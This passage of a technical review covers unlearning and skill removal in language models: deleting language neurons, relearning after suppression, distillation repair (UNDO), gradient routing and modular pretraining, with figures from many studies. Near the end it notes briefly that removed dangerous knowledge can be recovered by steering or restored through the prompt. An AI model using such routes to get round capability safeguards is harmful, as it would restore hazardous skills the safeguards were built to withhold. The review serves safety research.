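In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) identified which directions in a model's weights changed when it learned a set of facts in each language, and separated the part common to all the languages from the part specific to each. Removing the common part made the model forget the facts in every language. Removing one language's part made it forget them in that language, with little effect on the others. The model therefore seems to store facts partly in a shared form and partly in language-specific forms,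 so removing a language should leave the shared part intact if it changes only the language-specific parts.

Their broader finding, that most unlearning methods fail to carry over to other languages, is weaker evidence that facts survive. Only one of the seven methods they tried passed their test of forgetting in Spanish after unlearning in English. But a method can fail that test either because the model retains the facts or because it produces nonsense. In Llama 3, five of the six failing methods reduced the model's general usefulness in Spanish from 0.59 to below 0.1, so the model may have lost most of its ability to express the facts in Spanish.

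Unlearning a fact in one language can also spread to the language in which the model learned it. When Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts in Turkish and then made it unlearn them in English, its score on Turkish questions fell from 99 to 44. Unlearning them in Russian lowered the score only to 83. English may have a larger effect because it is closest to the shared stage. If so, removing English would put more knowledge at risk than removing Turkish.

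What survives also depends on which layer is changed. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to remove school chemistry from Llama 3.1 8B while keeping history and law. They trained the model to forget in English, Spanish and Portuguese, changing either layer 2 or layer 30. Changing layer 30 removed nothing, and accuracy on chemistry in English stayed at 86 percent. Changing layer 2 cut that accuracy to 2 percent, but accuracy on history and law also fell, from 58 to 1 percent in German and from 62 to 0 percent in Italian. Scores this far below guessing on a multiple-choice test again suggest that the model's answers were unusable.

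On this evidence, switching off language neurons near the end of the network should leave most facts in place. But the neurons LAPE finds in the same model are concentrated in layers 17 to 28, so not all of them are near the end. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu report that the model's representations depend least on language in layers 8 to 23, and that changing the weights there can remove a fact from all languages at once. Many of the language-specific neurons may therefore be in layers that hold knowledge shared across languages.

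## How easily does the language come back?

In most of the experiments described so far, the language comes back as soon as the researchers stop holding the neurons at zero.

No published study appears to have tested whether a single language returns when its neurons are permanently deleted and the model is trained further. In the closest studies, researchers zeroed weights that every language needs, deleted the neurons for a concept, or suppressed a language by other means. Their results suggest that a language would return with much less training than it first took, unless someone also rebuilt much of the rest of the model.

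### What a direct test would need

A direct test would be to delete the French neurons, train the damaged model on French text and track its NLL on French. The experimenter would also need to train the intact model on the same text, because more French text can improve even an intact model, and the comparison would show how much of the improvement is ordinary learning. Training a third model that had never seen French would show how long it takes to learn the language from scratch.

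The method of deletion matters too, because training can rebuild a neuron's output vector but can't revive a neuron whose weights are all zero.

### Zeroing weights that every language needs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, did retrain a damaged model, although the part they removed served all languages. They worked with individual weights in LLaMA-2 7B, in the attention blocks as well as the feed-forward layers. For each weight, they estimated how much the model's loss would change if the weight became zero:

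importance of a weight ≈ |weight × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. They added up the importance scores over training text in six languages, set the 1 percent of weights with the highest totals to zero, and trained the model on posts from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In one version the zeroed weights could change during this training, and in the other they stayed at zero. The table shows perplexity on separate Chinese and English texts.

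| Chinese training samples | Chinese, weights free to change | Chinese, weights held at zero | English, weights free to change | English, weights held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 million | 255 million | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| 2,000 | 6.05 | 674 | 14.4 | 158,000 |
| 20,000 | 6.56 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 32,500 |
| 50,000 | 6.18 | 9.13 | 31.6 | 12,500 |
| 200,000 | 5.60 | 6.25 | 449 | 5,300 |

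The control model had its least important 1 percent of weights zeroed instead. It started at 6.45 on Chinese and 14.0 on English, probably close to the intact model's scores.

The damaged model was at first far worse than blind guessing, which would give a perplexity of 32,000 with LLaMA-2's vocabulary. But training on 2,000 samples restored both languages when the zeroed weights could change. The model can hardly have relearned English from Chinese posts, so most of its English must have survived in the other 99 percent of the weights. The model could use it again once training had repaired something that both languages depend on. English got worse later because long training on Chinese alone makes the model forget it. The control model's English deteriorated about as much, to a perplexity of 488.

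So even an enormous rise in perplexity is poor evidence that a language is gone. Armstrong and colleagues raised Mistral's NLL on Chinese by 8.58 nats, and most of that increase might also be reversible, though nobody has checked.

Holding the weights at zero made recovery much slower. Chinese was still at 9.13 after 50,000 samples, at least 25 times as many as the other version needed. Deleting neurons completely should work more like this version, but it would probably do less lasting harm, because deleting only the French neurons would not damage the parts of the model that all languages share.

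Zhang and colleagues also came close to the missing experiment when they zeroed weights that were important for Russian but not for the other five languages. Perplexity rose from 12.1 to 41.4 on Russian (1.23 nats), from 9.4 to 22.6 on Ukrainian, and by less than 10 percent on the nine other languages in the comparison. They did not retrain this model.

### An early experiment with place names

In an early study of relearning, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted the neurons for one concept, place names, from three small models: DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They had first trained each model to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all of the model's neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling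 task.

The table shows F1 scores for names of all kinds. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the names that it finds.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 passes through the training data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
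| 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

The concept of place names also moved to earlier layers. Before the deletion, the last layer of DistilBERT had 22 percent of the neurons that respond most to place names, the largest share of any layer. After retraining it had 9 percent, and layer 4 had the largest share, 20 percent. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining it still did, but it responded more strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

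Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons are more likely to take over a concept if they already respond to something similar, though they warn that the relationship is loose. If that holds for languages, a model that has lost its French neurons might rebuild French in the neurons it uses for Spanish or Italian.

The study is weaker evidence about removing one particular concept, because deleting half of the neurons damaged performance generally. DistilBERT's F1 fell by 95 percent on place names and 96 percent on names in general. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did far more harm than deleting the chosen ones.

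It is also unclear whether the recovery was fast. The models had originally learned the labelling task in three passes through the data, so two passes of retraining are two thirds of the original training. DistilGPT2 performed better after retraining than it had before the deletion, which suggests that some of the improvement was ordinary learning. A later experiment on Korean addressed this problem by including a model that had never learned the ability.

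### Korean in a small model

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, as a baseline with no Korean.

They then suppressed the first model's Korean with three unlearning methods, none of which targets language-specific neurons. Gradient difference trains the model to predict Korean badly while still predicting English well. Maximum entropy trains it to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on Korean text. When the text is Korean, representation misdirection pushes the activations in some layers towards a random direction. The table gives the loss in nats per token.

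| Method | Korean, before | Korean, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 3.47 | 35.13 | 4.94 | 5.08 |
| Maximum entropy | 3.47 | 12.38 | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Representation misdirection (mildest setting tried) | 3.47 | 7.27 | 4.94 | 5.46 |

With a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 12.45 nats. Maximum entropy brought the model's loss almost exactly to that level and barely harmed its English. Gradient difference pushed the loss well above that level, which means the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

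To measure how much Korean was left, Lee and colleagues trained each model on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1 percent of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training data. They repeated this with a range of training settings and reported the best recovery at each point, so that a poor choice of settings could not make a removal look permanent. All three suppressed models relearned Korean quickly, much faster than the model that had never been trained on it.

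To check whether the language comes back because the unlearning methods are crude, the researchers tried an idealised form of unlearning. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs.

The three models now behaved alike on Korean, but they relearned it at different speeds. The fresh copy took about as long as the English-only model. The copy that started from the bilingual model was much faster. Since the two copies had the same teacher and data, the difference must come from their starting weights. Training had changed what the bilingual model did with Korean text without erasing everything it had learned about Korean.

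A damage matrix is poor evidence that a language has been permanently removed, because it records only a model's outputs. Two models can have the same NLL on Korean even if one never learned the language and the other could recover it after brief training.

Xiang and colleagues found similar results when they made models unlearn facts about invented authors rather than a language. They compared each model's internal vectors before and after unlearning and found that the changes were mostly in the later layers. They then computed a single direction from the difference and steered the model along it as it ran, without further training. This recovered 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5 7B and 90 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Finding the direction requires a copy of the model from before the unlearning, so the method is mainly useful for showing that the knowledge was still there.

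Deleting neurons could have a longer-lasting effect than either kind of suppression, because it destroys whatever the deleted weights held. But it leaves the rest of the model untouched. If much of a model's French is stored in neurons shared with Spanish or English, that part remains.

### Copying the suppressed model into fresh weights

The fresh copy suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues used the suppressed models as teachers in place of an English-only model, which a developer would normally not have. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce each teacher's outputs on the original mix of English and Korean text. This copying is called distillation, and many developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

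The student models relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the English-only model. This is probably because a student learns only what shows up in its teacher's outputs. A teacher suppressed by maximum entropy gives nearly the same flat prediction for any Korean text, so the student gets almost no information about Korean, even though half of the training text is Korean.

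The drawback of distillation is that the developer in effect has to train twice, because each distilled model went through as many training updates as the original. Training a new model on English text alone would also work, but someone would first have to identify and remove all the Korean. Distillation avoids most of that labelling, because the unlearning step needs labels for only about 0.01 percent of the training text. This advantage is smaller for languages than for most other skills, because languages are easy to label. Another option is to confine the language to chosen neurons from the start of training.

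To reduce the cost, the researchers damaged the suppressed model's weights only partly and then repaired them by distillation. They call this method UNDO, and it sets the weights to

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed stands for the suppressed model's weights and N for random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. If a weight is 0.80, its noise value is 0.50, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.35. When α and β are both 1, the old weights are discarded completely and the method becomes ordinary distillation into a fresh model.

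The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed one until it recovers at least 95 percent of that model's performance on English, or until it has gone through the training data once. The researchers score the result by its performance P on Korean after retraining:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

"Filtered" refers to the model trained only on English. Suppose that after the same Korean training the suppressed model has a loss of 4 nats, the filtered model 6 and the UNDO model 5. The robustness is then 0.5, halfway between plain suppression and never having learned Korean.

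For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the amount of computation. Shrinking the old weights by a fifth (α = 0.2) already slowed relearning noticeably. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35 percent of the original training text. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the original model, so a developer who could filter the data in advance would still do better to do so.

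The strength of the noise mattered much less than α. Shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work, which suggests that the benefit comes from damaging the whole network. Deleting only a few thousand neurons does not cause such widespread damage.

It is not yet clear how well the method works in larger models. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Retraining brought that knowledge back more slowly than it did after unlearning alone, but the model lost general ability. The table shows its accuracy after the repair on MMLU, where guessing would give 25 percent.

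| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The setting that worked well for Korean left this model scoring at the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair training, which is plausible because they used only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. If the repair needed the same share as in the small model, 35 percent, it would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many.

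### Training only the language's own neurons

There is also evidence from undamaged models. Zhao and colleagues trained each language's own neurons in Mistral 7B on 400 Wikipedia articles and got gains of about 2 to 3 points in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili. Those neurons hold only about 0.1 percent of the model's parameters. Training an equal number of random neurons did not raise the average score in any of the four languages.

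The experiment doesn't show whether so few documents, changing so few weights, could also restore a model's ability in a language after damage. They might, but the experiment used an intact model, which already knew much of the language. A gain of 2 or 3 points is a small adjustment compared with rebuilding that ability from near zero.

The random control suggests that the language would not come back easily if its neurons were permanently removed. Only other neurons could then be trained, and training other neurons on 400 documents brought no improvement in the control. But a damaged model would have far more to gain from the same text than an intact one, so its other neurons might respond differently.

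Part of the improvement also has little to do with the target language. English scores rose by 3.5 points on average, more than scores in any of the four languages, although the training text contained no English. PLND's sets include shared neurons, so the training may have improved something that several languages use.

Using 800 documents instead of 400 didn't help. Performance on five more widely used languages got worse, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia.

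Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues later found much less of a limit in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained the neurons that LAPE selected for 12 languages, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali, using up to 100 million tokens per language and changing between 0.2 and 1 percent of the parameters. When they varied the amount from 50 to 200 million tokens, five of seven languages improved with more text. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B, with translation scores in BLEU and the rest as percentages.

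| Test | Before training | Language's own neurons trained | Random neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English | 11.6 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Translation into English | 28.8 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| Reading questions | 66.5 | 66.8 | 59.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 44.9 | 34.1 |
| General ability, six tests | 63.1 | 63.0 | 58.8 |

For translation, it hardly mattered which neurons the researchers trained. Training random ones produced about 85 percent of the gain in translating from English, the test that requires writing the language. Given enough text, a model can evidently learn to write a language better through neurons with no special connection to it. Deleting the language-specific neurons would then do little to prevent relearning, though the comparison isn't exact, because those neurons were still working while the random ones were trained.

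The researchers also found that, in the later layers, the neurons' output vectors changed three to five times as much as the weights that determine when a neuron fires. If relearning works the same way, a deletion that zeroes only the output vectors removes the part of each neuron that training changes most readily and leaves the rest intact.

Mondal and colleagues failed to improve accuracy on XNLI by training language-specific neurons, but this is less of a contradiction than it seems, because all their training examples were in English. They also trained the attention layers in every run. Training random neurons alongside them gave about the same accuracy as training the language-specific ones, so the attention layers had probably already learned what the task required.

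The choice of neurons did matter for the model's other abilities. Training random neurons lowered the scores on reading, topic classification and general ability by 4 to 7 points, while training the language's own neurons maintained or raised them. A model that had to relearn a language without its original neurons might therefore regain the ability to write in it fairly easily but lose some of its general ability.

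## Would the same approach remove other skills?

Switching off neurons probably won't remove most other skills as cleanly as it removes a language. In models trained in the usual way, researchers using a score that picks out strong language neurons found none for school subjects, although with other scores they have found neurons that matter mainly for one kind of reasoning. Developers can also confine a skill to chosen neurons from the start of training. This has worked in small models for both biology and Spanish, but the model that had biology removed also lost some of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

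### The same test on school subjects

Armstrong and colleagues repeated their experiment on the same three models, with school subjects instead of languages. The subjects were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science, all taken from multiple-choice exams.

In each of the three models, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons had a share of activity above 0.60 for a language or for code. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share that high for a subject, and 99 percent of the neurons in each model had a share of 0.388 or less for any subject.

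The models still represent the subject of a question. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, identified the subject more than 85 percent of the time. A probe can do this without any specialised neurons by combining small differences across many neurons. Suppose 400 independent neurons each average 0.1 standard deviations higher on biology than on physics. A probe using one of these neurons would identify the subject about 52 percent of the time, but a probe using their sum would do so about 84 percent of the time.

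Switching off the top 2 percent of neurons for a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.121 to 0.181, depending on the model, after subtracting the random control. These figures appear to be fractions of 1, which would make the drop 12 to 18 percentage points. Accuracy on the other subjects fell by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues call these damage matrices flat and say that the ratio of intended damage to side effects never exceeds 2.4. That limit doesn't fit their other figures, because the model with the smallest side effects (0.031) must have a ratio of at least 0.121 / 0.031, or 3.9. The damage seems somewhat selective, though far less than for languages. The elementary science neurons were the least selective, and switching them off lowered accuracy on every subject.

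The comparison with languages is also uneven. The researchers measured damage to languages in nats on running text, and damage to subjects by exam accuracy, which can't fall much below chance.

The share score makes subject neurons hard to find because it averages over all the tokens in a question. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on biology terms and 1 on everything else, and a tenth of the tokens in biology questions are biology terms. Its average is 1.4 on biology and 1.0 on each of the other three subjects, so its biology share is 1.4 / 4.4, or 0.32. That is well below the 0.60 threshold, even though the neuron responds five times as strongly to biology terms as to other words. The score doesn't have this problem with Chinese neurons, because nearly every token in a Chinese text is Chinese.

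### Do separate tokens produce separate neurons?

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese and English consist largely of different tokens, so training on Chinese mostly adjusts weights that matter little for English. Over billions of tokens, some neurons end up being used only for Chinese. Biology and physics texts share their grammar and most of their words, so training on either adjusts largely the same weights, and no neurons specialise in one subject.

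This explanation fits the finding that C# and Java are hard to isolate, since they share many keywords with other programming languages. It fits code as a whole less obviously, because Python takes its keywords and many of its variable names from English, yet the models have strong code neurons. The evidence also covers only four broad subjects, and narrower ones might have neurons of their own. It comes from just three instruction-tuned models with at most 7 billion parameters. Most importantly, the researchers did not vary the training data, so they could not test whether separate tokens cause the separation.

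In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small models on different mixtures of two "languages" made from English. They gave every English token a twin and encoded each training text with either the original tokens or the twins, so the two languages had identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common.

The table shows how similar the weight adjustments were for the same text in both versions, where 1 means they pointed in the same direction and 0 means they were unrelated. It also gives perplexity on the second version and the perplexity of a model trained only on the same amount of text from a single version.

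| Mixture | Similarity of adjustments | Perplexity on second version | Perplexity with that version alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% first, 50% second | 0.07 | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| 90% first, 10% second | 0.53 | 32.8 | 48.4 |

With an even split, the model learned the two versions almost separately, and each version slightly hurt the model's performance on the other. This supports the token explanation, since the versions differed only in their tokens. With a 90/10 split, the model reused much of what it had learned from the first version. Separate tokens therefore do not always keep learning separate, especially when one language dominates the training text, as English does for many models.

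Schäfer and colleagues did not look for neurons specific to either version, and their results on the effect of imbalance were inconclusive for real languages. A closer test of the explanation would be to give biology articles their own set of tokens, train a model on those articles and ordinary text, and check whether neurons specific to biology appear.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

Skills appear more separate when neurons are scored by their effect on the answer than when they are scored by the share score. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers and selected the top 0.1 percent for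 each task. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the activations from the other problem in the pair and tested the model on the remaining tasks.

| Type of task used to choose neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks of that type | Accuracy drop on other types |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as grammar | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
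| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average value gave similar results. Shared vocabulary could explain part of the pattern, because physical problems mention objects and social ones mention feelings. But similar wording didn't fully explain the overlap between tasks' neurons. GPT-2, an old model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed no separation between the three kinds of reasoning.

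So some skills do have their own neurons, even when their texts share a language. It is hard to say why this result differs from that of the school-subject experiment, because these models are much larger and a type of reasoning is not the same as a subject. A biology exam, for example, may need recall, arithmetic and physical reasoning. The removals were also only partial, since models that started at about 81 percent on physical reasoning still answered roughly two thirds of those problems correctly afterwards.

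Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied skills closer to school subjects in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They scored neurons in a similar way on seven tests, including law, medicine and mathematics, and switched off the top 0.5 percent for each test. In three of seven models, the damage was mostly limited to the intended test. In the two Qwen3 models, results on almost every test collapsed. When the researchers left on the neurons that all seven tests shared, the damage became specific to the intended test in every model.

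However, many of these scores are too low to measure lost knowledge. Qwen3 8B fell from 68.2 to 0.3 percent on a multiple-choice medical exam, far below what guessing would score, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the three models with specific damage, started at only 5.0 percent on that exam and rose to 23.0 percent when the researchers switched off random neurons. Switching off the neurons chosen for a test of physical common sense doubled the model's score on that test. The method may be finding neurons for each exam's answer format as much as for its subject.

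### Training a skill into chosen neurons

If ordinary training doesn't give a skill its own neurons, a developer can change the training so that it does. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which parts of a network learn from which text. Ordinary training adjusts every weight according to its gradient, but gradient routing first multiplies some gradients by zero, or by another chosen number, depending on the text. The model still uses all its neurons to make predictions.

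Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, train the model while steering what it learns from the target text into those neurons, and then delete them. A short round of training on other text repairs the side effects.

Researchers also tried to confine virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons at first did more harm to ordinary web text (1.94 nats) than to virology text (1.69 nats). After repair and brief retraining on two virology documents, the remaining damage was 0.18 nats on virology text and 0.03 on web text. The virology figure was almost the same without the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

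Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. Once some neurons have learned to predict part of a subject, they also help predict related text that nobody labelled. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, so the rest of the network learns less from it. Data filtering, which removes the target text before training, lacks this protection because any text the filter misses trains the whole model.

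Selective Gradient Masking, the method of Shilov and colleagues, is a stricter version. It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the target skill and treats three kinds of text differently. For Spanish, the rules are:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as Spanish | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as English | Held at zero | All other weights |
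| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

Suppose training on a Spanish sentence would lower an ordinary weight by 0.04 and a reserved weight by 0.06. The program cancels the first change and makes the second. On labelled English text, the model is trained without the reserved weights, so that removing them later does little harm. At the end of training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero, including each neuron's input and output weights, so ordinary retraining should not revive them.

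The earlier form of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations, which also disturbs the gradients of weights further back in the network and lets the target text change some output weights outside the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients normally and cancel the unwanted ones just before updating the weights.

### Spanish in 64 neurons per layer

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on 466 million tokens of English children's stories and 718 million tokens of the same stories in Spanish. They reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. The vectors that represent individual tokens were trained on both languages, and the researchers did not remove them.

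To simulate an imperfect classifier, the researchers left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With 20 percent unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens that could change any of its weights. After they zeroed the reserved weights, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, the leak into the rest of the model was equivalent to training on about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish.

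That percentage may be too low because the researchers corrected their main results for uniformly low Spanish probabilities but did not correct the leakage calculation. In the corrected results, the method still removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled.

The leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the tests covered only models with 8 to 64 million parameters. In a trained model, unlabelled Spanish stories produced much stronger gradients in the reserved weights than unlabelled English stories did, as absorption predicts.

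The method made the model worse at English. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as a filtered model's was 80 percent of the way through training.

Shilov and colleagues tested how quickly the model could relearn biology, but they did not run this test for Spanish. The Korean experiments showed that measuring a high loss can't replace it.

### Biology in an English encyclopedia

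For this experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They reserved one attention head and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. A classifier assigned one topic to each article, so articles with other labels could also contain biology.

The researchers compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

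The table shows how many steps this took, at about 260,000 biology tokens per step. The other columns show how far each model was behind the ordinary one before retraining, as a share of training compute. For example, 99 percent means that the ordinary model could have done as well with 1 percent of its training compute.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Behind on biology | Behind on medicine, chemistry and environment | Behind on general topics |
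|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Representation misdirection (ordinary unlearning) | 50 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one, because the training time saved on biology was used for other topics.

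Google DeepMind's test of permanence compares relearning with learning from scratch. The nearest comparison here is the strictly filtered model, which Selective Gradient Masking matches. Part of the method's resistance to relearning could come from its slightly worse general performance, since a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by stopping the filtered models' training early, when their general performance was equally poor. Selective Gradient Masking then took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that the method had suppressed some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

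The damage to neighbouring subjects is the most important result for skills that share a vocabulary. Removing biology set the model back by 38 percent on medicine, chemistry and the environment, compared with 5 percent on subjects like history and geography. Some of this damage is unavoidable, because biology articles also teach medicine. Even the weak filter, which left every medical article in place, caused a loss of 7 percent.

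The result still shows that training can overcome the lack of subject neurons in ordinary models. This form of training made much of the biology removable, even though biology and chemistry share most of their words.

### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on subjects closer to dangerous ones. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of these four areas had its own module of 640 extra neurons per layer, alongside 6,400 shared neurons. Text from an area always updated that area's module and updated the shared weights about half the time.

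With a module switched off, the model did about as badly in that module's area as a model trained without the area's text. Retraining on about half a million tokens also restored about as little ability in both, while a model treated with ordinary unlearning recovered most of what it had lost. Results were similar for models with up to 5 billion parameters, and larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. However, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

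To test imperfect labels, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text. With the modules off, their model then did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training. A filtered model, which had learned from all the unlabelled text, did as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through. Absorption therefore seems to work for subjects written in ordinary English too. But the missing labels were random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language, and the modules might not absorb those.

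The 60 percent figure also reflects how much of a subject a model can predict from general English. In three example sentences, switching off the module mainly hurt predictions of specialist words such as "viral", "misclassify" and "fission". The model predicted grammar and ordinary words about as well as before. When a model loses Spanish, though, nearly every word of a Spanish text should become harder to predict.

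*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it targets unwanted behaviours learned in later training.

### Dangerous skills built on ordinary knowledge

Successfully removing a language shows that a model can lose one skill and keep most others when that skill has its own neurons. The ability to design a biological weapon would be much harder to remove, because it relies on reading, planning and a great deal of ordinary biology. If a developer removes only what is unique to weapons, the model keeps most of what the task requires. Removing the ordinary biology as well would make the model much less useful for medicine. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that gradient routing can't avoid this trade-off, though they hope it can make it less severe. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge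 in AI models* warns that some dangerous skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

An attacker can also put the removed information in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this. A dictionary and a grammar book would be a clumsy replacement for a removed language, but a few pages of laboratory instructions could give a model with good general knowledge of biology everything it lacks.

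Dangerous skills are also harder to test for. These biology and virology experiments measure how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect whether it can help someone carry out an attack. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

The training methods also can't be applied to a finished model, because a developer has to choose the skills and label at least some of the text before training begins. The options for an existing model are to find the relevant neurons after training or to use ordinary unlearning. Nobody has yet shown that neurons found after training can be used to remove a dangerous skill permanently while preserving related harmless knowledge.
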